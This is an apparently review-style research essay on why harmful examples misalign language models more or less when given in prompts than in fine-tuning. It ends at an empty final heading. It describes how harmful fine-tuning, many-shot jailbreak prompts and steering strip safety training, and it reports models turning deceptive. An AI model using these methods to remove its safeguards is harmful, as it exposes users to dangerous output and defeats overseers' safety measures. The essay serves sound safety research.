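# Experiments that test why language models resist bad examples differently in prompts and in training

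## What the gap is and how it is measured

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but examples of bad answers can undo that training, whether an experimenter puts them in the prompt or trains the model further on them. The two methods often affect the same model differently. A model may read dozens of bad answers in its prompt and still behave well, then misbehave widely after a short training run on similar material, though the reverse could also happen. Researchers disagree about why the effects differ. Proposed explanations range from unequal dose (a training run delivers more evidence than a prompt does) to shallow safety training that changed little beyond the first words of a reply, and several of them predict the same main result. Researchers need experiments designed to tell these explanations apart, and for that they must agree on which quantity to explain.

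### How a prompt and a training run act on a model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the text and on the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training. To compute the probabilities, the model produces a long list of intermediate numbers for each token at each layer. Researchers call these numbers activations. The activations change with the text, while the weights stay the same from one conversation to the next.

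Pretraining on a large body of text teaches a model to predict the next token, which is a different goal from being helpful and harmless (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*). Developers reduce this mismatch with instruction tuning, in which the model imitates good answers, and with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. Safety training is the part that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. The model still only predicts tokens afterwards, but the opening of a refusal is now the likely continuation of a harmful request.

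Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures such a change. It compares two probability distributions over the same options and gives the average extra surprise for someone who expects the second distribution when the tokens come from the first. Suppose a model opens its reply to a harmful request with "Sure" half the time and "Sorry" half the time before safety training, and with "Sorry" 90% of the time and "Sure" 10% of the time afterward. The divergence of the new distribution from the old is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If the two versions give identical probabilities twenty tokens later, the divergence at that position is zero. Swapping the two distributions in the formula gives 0.51 instead of 0.37, so anyone who reports a KL divergence has to state its direction.

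In-context learning is what happens when a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt. The examples change the activations and leave the weights alone, which is how *Comparing the learning dynamics of in-context learning and fine-tuning in language models* separates it from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is further training on a chosen dataset. Qi and colleagues write its objective for $m$ examples, each with a system prompt $s_i$ (the developer's standing instructions), a user message $u_i$ and a target answer $a_i$, as a search for the change $\Delta\theta$ to the weights $\theta$ that minimises

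$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta).$$

Fine-tuning gradually adjusts the weights until the target answers become probable. Many experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains pairs of small matrices. The product of each pair is added to one of the original weight matrices.

### The susceptibility gap

In-context induction means producing misaligned behaviour by placing examples in the prompt, with the weights unchanged. Weight-level induction means producing it by fine-tuning on examples. The susceptibility gap is the difference between how far the two routes shift the same model's behaviour on the same test questions. If $r$ is the rate of bad answers and $c$ the rate in a control condition, then

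$$G = (r_{\text{train}} - c_{\text{train}}) - (r_{\text{prompt}} - c_{\text{prompt}}).$$

The simplest control for both routes is the untouched model, in which case $c$ cancels and $G$ is $r_{\text{train}} - r_{\text{prompt}}$. A stricter design gives each route its own control, comparing the prompted model with one given harmless examples in its prompt, and the fine-tuned model with one fine-tuned on harmless examples. $G$ is positive if training moved the model further and negative if the prompt did.

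The size and sign of $G$ can vary even within a model family. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a Gemini model eight pieces of harmful advice on finance or sport in its prompt and then asked it unrelated questions. The rate of misaligned replies was 30.0 points higher for finance and 31.6 points higher for sport when the advice appeared as an assistant's answers for the model to continue than when the same text appeared as documents to consult. Several other frontier and open-weight models showed no such difference. The Gemini result shows that *Training Model to Predict Its Own Generalization*, by Qiu, Cloud and Roger, was too general in describing this kind of misalignment as something that fine-tuning produces and prompts do not.

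Results on the training side vary as much. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent broad misbehaviour after narrow fine-tuning in only 2 of 12 open models, and finds that it emerges late, after the model has nearly finished learning the task. The measured gap therefore also depends on training length, and an experimenter who stops early could measure a small gap, or none, in a model that would have shown a large one later.

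The choice of dataset affects the results in both training and prompts. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on insecure code produces broad misalignment only in the coding variants of the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families. *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts using question-and-answer datasets that earlier researchers had built for fine-tuning. Llama 3.3 70B took on Adolf Hitler's persona after about six individually harmless biographical facts about him. Datasets of German city names, Israeli dishes and bird names had almost no effect in the prompt, even with 90 examples.

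Evidence is weaker for a negative gap, where prompts misalign a model more than training does. The closest evidence comes from factual learning. Fine-tuned models can fail at simple reversals of relations they were trained on, and *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) describes different patterns of generalisation when the facts are in the context. These findings are a reason to leave the sign of the gap open, but they don't show that a negative gap ever occurs.

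### Counting bad answers

Two outcome measures are the most common. One is the harmful response rate, the share of test requests that get a harmful answer, which papers often call the attack success rate. Qi and colleagues, for instance, wrote 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. They had GPT-4 score each reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness and calculated the share that scored 5.

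A model may give some harmful answers even without an attack, so *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) pairs every attack success rate with a baseline rate on the unmodified requests. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that two rates must also estimate the same kind of quantity, with instruments that validly measure it. The paper discusses prompting and sets fine-tuning aside, but a comparison of the two can easily break this condition, because resampling a prompt takes much less compute than repeating a training run. If a request has a 5% chance of a harmful answer on each attempt, the chance of at least one in 50 attempts is about 92%. An experimenter who compares the best of 50 prompts with a single reply from a fine-tuned model is therefore comparing two different quantities.

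The other measure is the emergent misalignment rate. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour on unrelated questions after exposure to narrow bad examples. Betley and colleagues discovered it, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, recount, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and it began giving harmful answers that had nothing to do with programming. The test questions here are mostly harmless and open-ended, so a refusal count would miss the effect. Instead a second language model, the judge, reads each answer and gives it two scores from 0 to 100. In the judge prompts that *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reproduces, an alignment score of 0 means completely misaligned with human values, and a coherence score of 0 means nonsense. Liu and colleagues count an answer $y$ as misaligned when

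$$\text{alignment}(y) < 30 \quad\text{and}\quad \text{coherence}(y) \ge 50.$$

The coherence floor is needed because a judge tends to give garbled text a low alignment score. Without it, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) explains, the misalignment rate would rise whenever fluency fell. Liu and colleagues keep incoherent answers in the denominator and count them as not misaligned, whereas Domingues and colleagues exclude them. If 40 of 100 answers are incoherent and 15 of the rest are misaligned, the first rule gives a rate of 15% and the second 25%. The choice of rule could distort the susceptibility gap in particular, because fine-tuning can greatly reduce coherence and a prompt need not. In the experiments of Domingues and colleagues, fine-tuning lowered the share of coherent answers from Qwen3-8B by 26.5 percentage points on average.

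The questions need screening as well. The standard list includes "How do I make a quick buck?", and a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice will probably give risky answers to it, which is just the behaviour it was trained on. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis on 35 questions unrelated to finance, physical risk and similar topics. The rate was still 28.6% with finance demonstrations, against 1.1% with documents.

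Even with clean questions, the measured misalignment rate depends on the judge and on whether a score exactly at the threshold counts. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, varied these choices when re-scoring identical answers and got rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on innocuous but odd material and found that 5.88% of coherent answers were misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 4.52% after training on scatological themes. A rate of 5% in a fine-tuned model may therefore have nothing to do with its examples being bad.

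The direction of a measured effect is less sensitive to scoring choices than its size. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), moving the alignment threshold from 20 to 40 changed the average effect of a further training stage from −1.6 to −6.7 points on the same half a million scored answers, yet at least 96% of the runs kept the same sign at every threshold. An explanation that predicts only the direction of the gap between prompting and training can still be tested if the judge changes, but testing a prediction of the gap's size requires the same judge, thresholds and denominator for both.

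### Equal rates, different behaviour

A single rate also hides what kind of misbehaviour it counts. Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark, EMERGE, to find out how much this matters. They fine-tuned 8 open-weight models on each of 13 datasets and scored eight behaviours separately, among them deception, sycophancy, discrimination and dangerous content, on 3,202 test items. They removed items that overlapped with the subject of the training data, and trained matched controls on harmless answers to the same prompts for 12 of the datasets. They express each shift as a fraction of the room left above the model's starting rate:

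$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}.$$

For comparison, they computed the usual emergent misalignment rate from eight open-ended questions. This rate tracked the average shift well, with a rank correlation of 0.84 across the 104 fine-tuned models, but was much worse at indicating which behaviours had changed. Of 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Models fine-tuned on insecure code averaged a rate of zero on the eight questions, but their discrimination score shifted by 0.18.

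Deception accounts for 63% of the largest disagreements in those pairs, but this figure calls for some caution because the judges were not very reliable at scoring deception. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, one judge's agreement with a human annotator on deception was 0.44 and the other's was 0.36, based on about two dozen items. Each model also had only one training run per dataset. Still, the disagreements point to a limit of the susceptibility gap. If a prompt and a training run both bring a model to 20%, the measured gap is zero, even though the prompt may have made the model sycophantic and the training run may have made it deceptive. EMERGE has no in-context arm, so its results can't be used to tell how often this happens.

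Training barely shifted one of the eight models, Qwen3.8-27B, on anything (0.001 on average), so any prompt that misaligned it at all would give it a negative gap under this training recipe. Domingues and colleagues suspect the recipe is the cause, because the adapters left the token-mixing part of 48 of the model's 64 layers untouched. A null result from training can mean either that the model is resistant or that the adapter changed too little of it.

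### Percentage points or log-odds

The remaining choice is whether to measure the gap in percentage points or in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of a bad answer to the chance of a good one. A gap can appear on one scale and not on the other, as these invented figures show.

| Route | Harmless examples | Bad examples | Shift in points | Odds multiplied by | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
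| Prompt | 1% | 10% | 9 | 11 | 2.40 |
| Training | 10% | 55% | 45 | 11 | 2.40 |

Training raised the rate of bad answers by five times as many percentage points as the prompt did, a gap of 36 points. In log-odds the gap is zero, because training and the prompt each multiplied the odds of a bad answer by 11. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* notes that some interactions disappear when the scale changes, a problem well known in psychology.

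When both routes share one control, the gap within a single model cannot vanish like this, since 10% and 55% differ on any scale. But comparisons between gaps still depend on the scale. Suppose a lightly safety-trained model reaches 10% when the bad examples are in the prompt and 55% when it is trained on them, and that after more safety training the figures are 1% and 10%. The extra safety training appears to shrink the gap when it is measured in percentage points, from 45 to 9, but the gap in log-odds is unchanged.

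The EMERGE data contain a milder real case. Averaged over the datasets, fine-tuning raised the deception rate by 23.7 points in Llama-3.3-70B and by 12.3 points in Gemma-4-31B. But Gemma started from a far higher rate, so its rate had less room to rise. As fractions of the distance from the starting rate to 100%, the increases were nearly equal, at 0.446 for Llama and 0.425 for Gemma.

No scale is correct for every purpose. Someone who wants to know how many users will get a bad answer should use percentage points. Berczi and colleagues propose that prompts and training both add evidence on a log-odds scale, so a test of that idea has to use log-odds. Log-odds causes problems near zero, where a rise from 0.1% to 1% counts for almost as much as a rise from 10% to 55%, and a rate of exactly 0% has no finite value. In drug testing, where choosing a scale is also a problem, *A shape-constrained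 regression and wild bootstrap framework for reproducible drug synergy testing* recommends using log-odds by default for bounded data and reporting results on two or more scales when the right one is uncertain. Experimenters have to name the main scale before they see the results, or they can pick the one that best supports the explanation they favour.

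## The competing explanations and what each predicts

Suppose training on bad examples misaligns a model much more than putting them in a prompt does, when both are measured with the same judge, questions and scale. At least five explanations would fit. In three of them (shallow safety, prompt-only coverage and masking), the gap comes from how developers train models to be safe. In two more (unequal dose and different updates), it comes from differences between prompting and training themselves. Those two could be true even if the gap has nothing to do with safety training, which is the null possibility.

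### Unequal dose

The simplest explanation is that training usually involves more bad examples than a prompt does. This is often true, because a prompt has to fit into the model's context window, whereas a training run can use thousands of examples and pass over them several times. The explanation also requires that bad examples shift behaviour the same way in both settings, and that the shift grows with the amount of material. If all this holds, the difference in resistance should vanish once the amount of material is equal.

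Equal doses are hard to define, though. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) gave LLaMA-7B the same one to eight examples of ordinary classification tasks in its prompt and in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning made 200 passes over them, so a model given eight examples processed 1,600 in training and eight in the prompt. The prompt still gave better accuracy in most settings. On news classification, the fine-tuned model reached 42% with eight examples and needed 512 to reach 69%. Repeating a few examples many times is evidently no substitute for adding more examples. Defenders of the dose explanation therefore have to say in advance whether they are counting distinct examples, tokens or passes. Otherwise, they can attribute any remaining gap to a dose counted some other way.

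### Shallow safety

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. Before any safety training, the pretrained Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of test requests, but to only 2.1% when the experimenters started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". The model had already learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so safety training can succeed by making such openings likely and changing little else.

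The usual training methods don't require a model to learn more than how to refuse at the start of an answer. People who write example answers for training don't start with harmful instructions and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never starts a harmful answer, so it is almost never penalized for continuing one. Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained models with their pretrained versions, token by token, on harmful answers. The KL divergence between the two was far higher at the first few tokens than later on.

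Harmful fine-tuning produces its largest gradients on the same tokens, those that open a harmful answer, because a safety-trained model gives them very low probability. The training loss for a token is −log *p*, so a target token with probability 0.001 contributes 6.9, and one with probability 0.5 contributes 0.7. Six updates on 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's harmful response rate from 1.5% to 87.9%.

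This explains why training works so fast, but it explains the gap between training and prompting only if examples in a prompt change the opening tokens less than training does. That isn't obvious, since those examples also show answers that open without a refusal. The explanation also fits the harmful response rate better than the emergent misalignment rate, because the questions used to measure emergent misalignment are mostly harmless, so there is usually no refusal for training to remove.

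### Prompt-only coverage

Safety training can be written as a search for weights $\theta$ that keep the harm $L$ of a model's replies low over some collection of prompts $X$:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim X}\, L(x;\theta).$$

Developers can include hostile prompts in $X$, but this objective has no term for $L(x;\theta+\Delta\theta)$, the harm after someone trains the model further. The prompt-only-coverage explanation combines this gap with the claim that models become robust to what they were trained on and little else. A model would then resist bad examples in its prompt because it was trained on similar prompts, but harmful training would still change its behavior because it was never trained to withstand changes to its weights.

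Some evidence supports the part about prompts. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed 32 harmful question-and-answer pairs before each request from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 63.5% of the requests. Two methods of extra safety training on hostile multi-turn conversations cut that to 28.0% and 25.0%. Practice on hostile prompts therefore protects against in-context induction, but this comparison did not include harmful fine-tuning. If the same practice protected equally well against harmful training, the explanation would be wrong.

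### Masking and erasure

On the masking view, safety training adds a thin control to a model that already represents which requests are harmful. Further training can disable the control by changing the weights, whereas a prompt leaves the weights unchanged and works only if the control fails to catch it. This view predicts that training gets past the control more effectively than prompting does, and that the model still knows which requests are harmful afterwards. The erasure view predicts that harmful training destroys this knowledge.

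*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* provides evidence that the control is thin. It examines three methods of safety training on synthetic data, all of which changed the weights only slightly. The changes sent unsafe inputs into the null space of the weights (the directions that a weight matrix maps to zero), so the model's activations formed separate clusters for safe and unsafe inputs. Jailbreak prompts worked by producing activations close to the safe cluster. This fits the masking account of prompts but doesn't show what harmful training does to the control.

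On the training side, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that further fine-tuning on just 200 benign samples completely removed the misalignment caused by fine-tuning on insecure code. Such a quick recovery suggests that the model still had the knowledge, but doesn't establish it alone, because a model that had lost the knowledge might relearn it just as quickly. The masking explanation predicts savings, meaning that restoring safety takes less training than teaching it to a model that never had it.

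### Different updates

A prompt and a training run might also do different things to a model. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, developed the most precise version of this idea, although they applied it to steering and not to training. Steering means adding a fixed vector to a model's activations while it runs. They treat the model as if it held a degree of belief in a latent concept $c$, such as "the speaker I am playing is a psychopath", against the alternative $c'$ that the speaker is not. By Bayes' rule, after a prompt $x$,

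$$\log \frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c'\mid x)} = \log \frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log \frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x\mid c')}.$$

The first term on the right is the prior, the model's leaning before it reads any examples. The second is the evidence in the prompt. If every example counted equally, the evidence would grow in proportion to the number of examples $N$. In practice later examples add less, so Bigelow and colleagues use $\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$, where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the evidence and $\alpha$ sets how fast it tails off. They also assume that the model represents the concept as a direction in its activations. Adding $m$ units of that direction then changes the log-odds by a constant amount $a$ per unit, whatever the prompt. With $b$ for the log prior odds, the full formula is

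$$\log \frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c'\mid x)} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

To illustrate with invented values, let $b=-6$, $\gamma=1$, $\alpha=0.5$ and $a=2$. The evidence is then the square root of the number of examples, and one unit of steering adds 2 to the log-odds.

| Examples in the prompt | Log-odds without steering | Rate without steering | Rate with one unit of steering |
|---|---|---|---|
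| 0 | −6 | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| 16 | −2 | 11.9% | 50.0% |
| 36 | 0 | 50.0% | 88.1% |
| 64 | 2 | 88.1% | 98.2% |

The unsteered model passes 50% at 36 examples and the steered model at 16. Steering adds the same amount to the log-odds in every row, but it raises the probability by less than 2 percentage points with no examples and by 38 points with 16. A change in the prior could therefore go unnoticed in ordinary tests and show up only when the prompt also contains some evidence.

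Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on yes-or-no questions about five personas, with up to 128 examples in the prompt. Its predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit correlated with the model's behaviour at 0.98, and its predictions of the number of examples needed to pass 50% correlated at 0.97. The formula also did well on Qwen, Gemma and a larger Llama model. It breaks down under strong steering, when answers drift towards 50% whatever the prompt contains. Steering had no clear effect on some models, including phi-4-mini. The tests used only one way of building the steering vectors, and the theory assumes just two competing concepts.

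### From steering to fine-tuning

The different-update explanation of the gap needs training to act like steering: examples in a prompt add evidence, while training on them changes the prior. The formula would become

$$\log \frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c'\mid x)} = b + \Delta b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha},$$

where $\Delta b$ is the effect of training. If training changes only the prior, then plotting log-odds against the number of examples in the prompt should give parallel curves before and after training. If training also changes how the model reads evidence, $\gamma$ or $\alpha$ will change and the curves won't be parallel.

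Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that fine-tuning can amount to steering. They trained low-rank adapters in single layers of Gemma 3 12B, on tasks such as always choosing the riskier option, and looked at what each adapter added to the activations at 40 token positions. The added vectors almost always lay along a single line, even though half of the positions were in an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. On three of the four tasks, a steering vector trained from scratch did at least as well as the adapter. But on two of those three, the vector acted only on particular codenames, which is narrower than a change of prior that affects every prompt. None of the tasks tested emergent misalignment.

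There is also a theoretical reason to expect training to add to the log-odds. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, start from the standard result for training that maximises a reward $r$ with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. The best achievable model is

$$\pi_*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. If a bad answer earns 2 more reward than a good one and $\beta$ is 0.5, training adds 4 to the log-odds of the bad answer. With the invented numbers above, that is as much as 16 examples in the prompt would add. Bhalla and colleagues also used prompts to limit what training teaches. They added unwanted traits such as overconfidence to 5% of a model's training data, and found that the model picked up much less of a trait if its prompt during training already accounted for it. A prompt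 and a training run can evidently do some of the same work. However, the formula describes where training ends up, and a short run may stop far from there. The reward also depends on the prompt $x$, so the shift need not be the same everywhere, as a pure change of prior would be.

*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training changes only the prior. Small models were trained on sequences from five artificial sources and then fine-tuned on one of them. A little fine-tuning strongly changed the models' prior over sources but left their knowledge of each source mostly intact, while more fine-tuning damaged that knowledge too. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, disturbed the knowledge more. In Llama 3.1 8B, instruction tuning had lowered the prior on unsafe behaviour, but enough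 examples in the prompt still brought the behaviour back. Light training therefore plausibly changes only the prior, but heavy training probably changes more than that. Support for the Bayesian explanation is also limited, because curves with no Bayesian basis fitted the data about equally well.

### Do prompts act like training steps?

According to a rival theory, a prompt is already a kind of training. Chen and colleagues use this theory to explain why adding harmful examples makes a jailbreak stronger. If they are right, the same examples should have much the same effect in a prompt as in training. That would undercut the different-update explanation and leave unequal dose as a natural cause of the difference in resistance.

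They rely on a theorem that Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved. Let $A(x)$ be the output of an attention layer for a query $x$ alone, and $A(C,x)$ its output when examples $C$ come first. Let $W$ be the weight matrix that acts next. Define

$$\Delta_x W = \frac{W\,[A(C,x)-A(x)]\,A(x)^{\top}}{\lVert A(x)\rVert^{2}}.$$

Multiplying $W+\Delta_x W$ by $A(x)$ gives exactly $W A(C,x)$. A model with altered weights and no examples therefore computes the same thing as the original model with the examples. Dherin and colleagues confirmed this in a ten-layer model trained on linear regression, where the two computations agreed to about one part in a million.

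Chen and colleagues go further and treat the effect of $N$ examples as a gradient step on the training loss $\mathcal{L}$. To first order, such a step would move the activations $Z$ for a query by

$$\Delta Z \approx -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_\theta Z\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_i,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. They also measured how the activations for a fixed harmful request changed as they added examples to the prompt. In Llama and Qwen models, the activations moved steadily from the region of harmful requests to that of harmless ones.

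The weakest part of the argument is the claim that this is a step on the *training* loss. Dherin and colleagues themselves point out that any sequence of weight changes can be rewritten as gradient steps on some loss. They showed that their loss exactly matches that of a real learning task only for a regression problem, using hand-chosen weights and attention without its usual softmax function. Shen and colleagues calculated that an earlier construction of this kind would need more than 99.99% of the entries in some of LLaMA's weight matrices to be zero, far more than in the real matrices. In another proposal, a transformer simulates the training of a smaller one as it reads, but according to *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023), there is no known indication that real models do this. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) analyses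 such weight updates at different token positions, within and between a transformer's blocks, but leaves models trained on language for future work.

The first-order formula doesn't fill this gap, because it assumes that the examples cause a gradient step and describes only how that step would change the activations. It also holds only if the step is small. Because the formula divides by $N$, 32 similar examples would move the activations no further than one example does, unless $\eta$ grows with $N$. But increasing $\eta$ makes the small-step assumption harder to defend for the long prompts that the theory is meant to explain.

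An update that matches the prompt exactly on one query may not match it on others, because $\Delta_x W$ depends on $x$, whereas fine-tuning produces one set of weights for every prompt. If a second query $x'$ has $A(x')$ at right angles to $A(x)$, the update computed for $x$ has no effect on the answer to $x'$, even if the examples would have changed that answer a great deal. Dherin and colleagues conclude that, in general, no single weight update reproduces a prompt exactly. They did find a fixed update that came close across many queries, but in a one-layer model trained on linear regression. Emergent misalignment concerns how behaviour spreads to unrelated questions, where the equivalence is least secure.

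Tests on language models also count against the theory. Shen and colleagues found that, with the same examples, the ten most likely next tokens overlapped less between prompting and fine-tuning than between two orderings of one prompt. Prompting was also much more sensitive to the order of the examples than fine-tuning was. Position matters in Chen and colleagues' defence too. A single example of a refusal cut the rate of harmful responses from 63.5% to 58.0% when it was at the start of the prompt, and to 4.2% when it was at the end. These effects are hard to explain with a sum of gradients, which is the same in any order. A version of the theory with one update per token could allow for order, but Chen and colleagues' account also requires the example to change the activations at the harmful request. The example that worked came after the request, and tokens in these models can attend only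 to earlier tokens, so it can only have affected what the model computed later.

Experimenters can't assume that the same examples will have the same effect in a prompt as in training, so they have to test both. Prompts and training may still work alike in some respects.

### A gap unrelated to safety

The null hypothesis predicts that the same gap between prompting and fine-tuning would appear in a model that never had safety training, and for harmless traits as well as harmful ones. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* supports part of this. A version of GPT-4o without safety training also became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad advice, so fine-tuning can cause misalignment even when there is no safety training to undo. The null hypothesis also predicts that prompts would fall short of fine-tuning by the same amount in such a model. Testing this requires putting the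 bad examples in that model's prompt as well.

Other evidence points to pretraining. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations on particular questions before narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards. This worked with the pretrained model as well as with the instruction-tuned one, so some of the pattern may already exist before safety training begins. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, which tested factual learning rather than safety, models given matched data could generalise more flexibly from the prompt than from fine-tuning. If misbehaviour spread in the same way, the gap would be negative.

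### Which explanations can be true together

Several of these explanations are compatible. The thin control in the masking explanation could be the preference for refusing in the first few tokens, so shallow safety and masking could describe the same thing. Prompt-only coverage could be true alongside both. A larger dose in training could widen a gap that has some other cause. Training could also change a model's prior while leaving its knowledge of harm intact, as masking requires.

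Other combinations are impossible. Unequal dose can't explain the whole gap if part of it remains at equal doses. A single training run can't both preserve and destroy the same piece of knowledge, though it could preserve some pieces and destroy others. The null rules out shallow safety, prompt-only coverage and masking as causes of the gap, but it is compatible with unequal dose and different updates.

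### What each explanation predicts

Four experiments could distinguish between the explanations. Experimenters could give a model the same amount of the same data in prompts and in training, or teach a model to return to a refusal after starting a harmful answer. They could also retrain a misaligned model for safety and measure how much less safety training it needs than it did the first time, or probe its activations.

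Shallow safety predicts that recovery takes little training but shows little savings, because teaching a few opening tokens also takes little training the first time. A pure change of prior also predicts little savings, since two models with the same prior should need the same amount of safety training whatever their history. In the probing experiments, unequal dose predicts that prompting and training move activations in the same direction. The different-update explanation predicts the same, at least in Bigelow and colleagues' version, where examples and steering both act on belief in a single concept. A shared misalignment direction would therefore not distinguish these two explanations.

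The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the only cause of the gap, measured in log-odds. Within a column, the same letter means the same predicted result.

| Explanation | Match the data and dose | Deepen safety | Retrain for safety | Probe the internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal dose | Gap closes | Gap does not shrink (B) | No specific prediction | Both routes move activations in the same direction (D) |
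| Shallow safety | Gap remains (A) | Gap shrinks | Little savings (C) | Model still represents harmfulness after training (E) |
| Prompt-only coverage | Gap remains (A) | Gap does not shrink (B) | No specific prediction | No specific prediction |
| Masking | Gap remains (A) | Gap shrinks only if the control acts on the opening tokens | Large savings | Model still represents harmfulness after training (E) |
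| Erasure | Gap remains (A) | No specific prediction | Little savings (C) | Model no longer represents harmfulness after training |
| Different updates | Gap remains (A), possibly negative | Gap does not shrink (B) | Little savings (C) | Both routes move activations in the same direction (D) |
| Null | Same result in a model without safety training | Gap does not shrink (B) | No specific prediction | Same result in a model without safety training |

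## How to give a model the same examples in its prompt and in its training

An experimenter can test the unequal-dose explanation by giving one model the same bad examples by both routes and checking whether the gap closes. This is a matched-data comparison. Take a model with weights $\theta$ and an ordered set $D$ of $n$ examples, each a user message with a bad answer. In the prompt arm, the examples come before a test question $q$, and the model answers with its original weights. In the training arm, the experimenter fine-tunes the model on $D$, which changes the weights by $\Delta\theta_D$, and then asks $q$ without the examples. The two arms draw their answers $y$ from

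$$p(y \mid D, q;\ \theta) \quad\text{and}\quad p(y \mid q;\ \theta+\Delta\theta_D).$$

If a gap remains when the prompt and the training run contain the same amount of bad examples, it is evidence against unequal dose as the explanation only if nothing else that affects the answers differs between the two arms, and "the same amount" means the same thing in a prompt as in a training run. Even then, the result doesn't favour any one rival explanation, because the main rivals all predict a remaining gap.

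### What has to be equal

The prompting and training arms have to start from the same model checkpoint and use the same number of examples. Past studies often did not do this. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) reviewed these studies in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* and attributed much of their disagreement to unequal set-ups. Some compared models of different sizes, some gave one method more examples, and one stopped fine-tuning after a single pass through the training data.

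The examples should also have the same format in the prompt as in training. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote training datasets without changing their content, for instance by turning bad medical advice into short computer functions that return the same advice. Misalignment after training fell by 52.5% on average. The prompt should therefore present the examples as earlier turns of a conversation, using the training file's chat template (the markers that separate the user's messages from the assistant's).

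The template can differ between training and use. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes a correction for this in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, whose template handles written reasoning that the training data did not contain. It also used the same split of 4,100 training and 400 evaluation items for the aligned and misaligned versions of each dataset, so that only the answers differed. Harmless controls for the prompt and training arms could be built the same way. Bad and harmless answers should also be about equally long. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that most of an apparently rapid return to good behaviour disappeared when they controlled for response length.

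At test time, both arms need the same questions, system prompt, judge, coherence filter and sampling settings. Zhang and colleagues drew 50 or 100 answers per question at temperature 1, which follows the model's own probabilities, whereas Li and colleagues always took the most probable next token. Suppose a single token decides whether an answer is bad, and its probability is 40% in the prompt arm and 60% in the training arm. The gap between the arms would be 20 points when sampling at temperature 1, but 100 points when always taking the most probable token, because the rates of bad answers would be 0% and 100%.

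Even when both arms get the same test questions, the choice of questions could favour one arm. Li and colleagues measured how far each question lay from the training data in the original model's activations. After training on insecure code, four models gave more harmful answers to questions closer to that data, with an average correlation of −0.75 between distance and harm. With eight examples of evil answers in the prompt instead, the correlation was +0.43. The prompt and the training data contained different examples, which may account for some of this contrast. But a test set made up mostly of questions close to the training data could exaggerate the effect of training, so experimenters should include questions at many distances.

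### What cannot be equal

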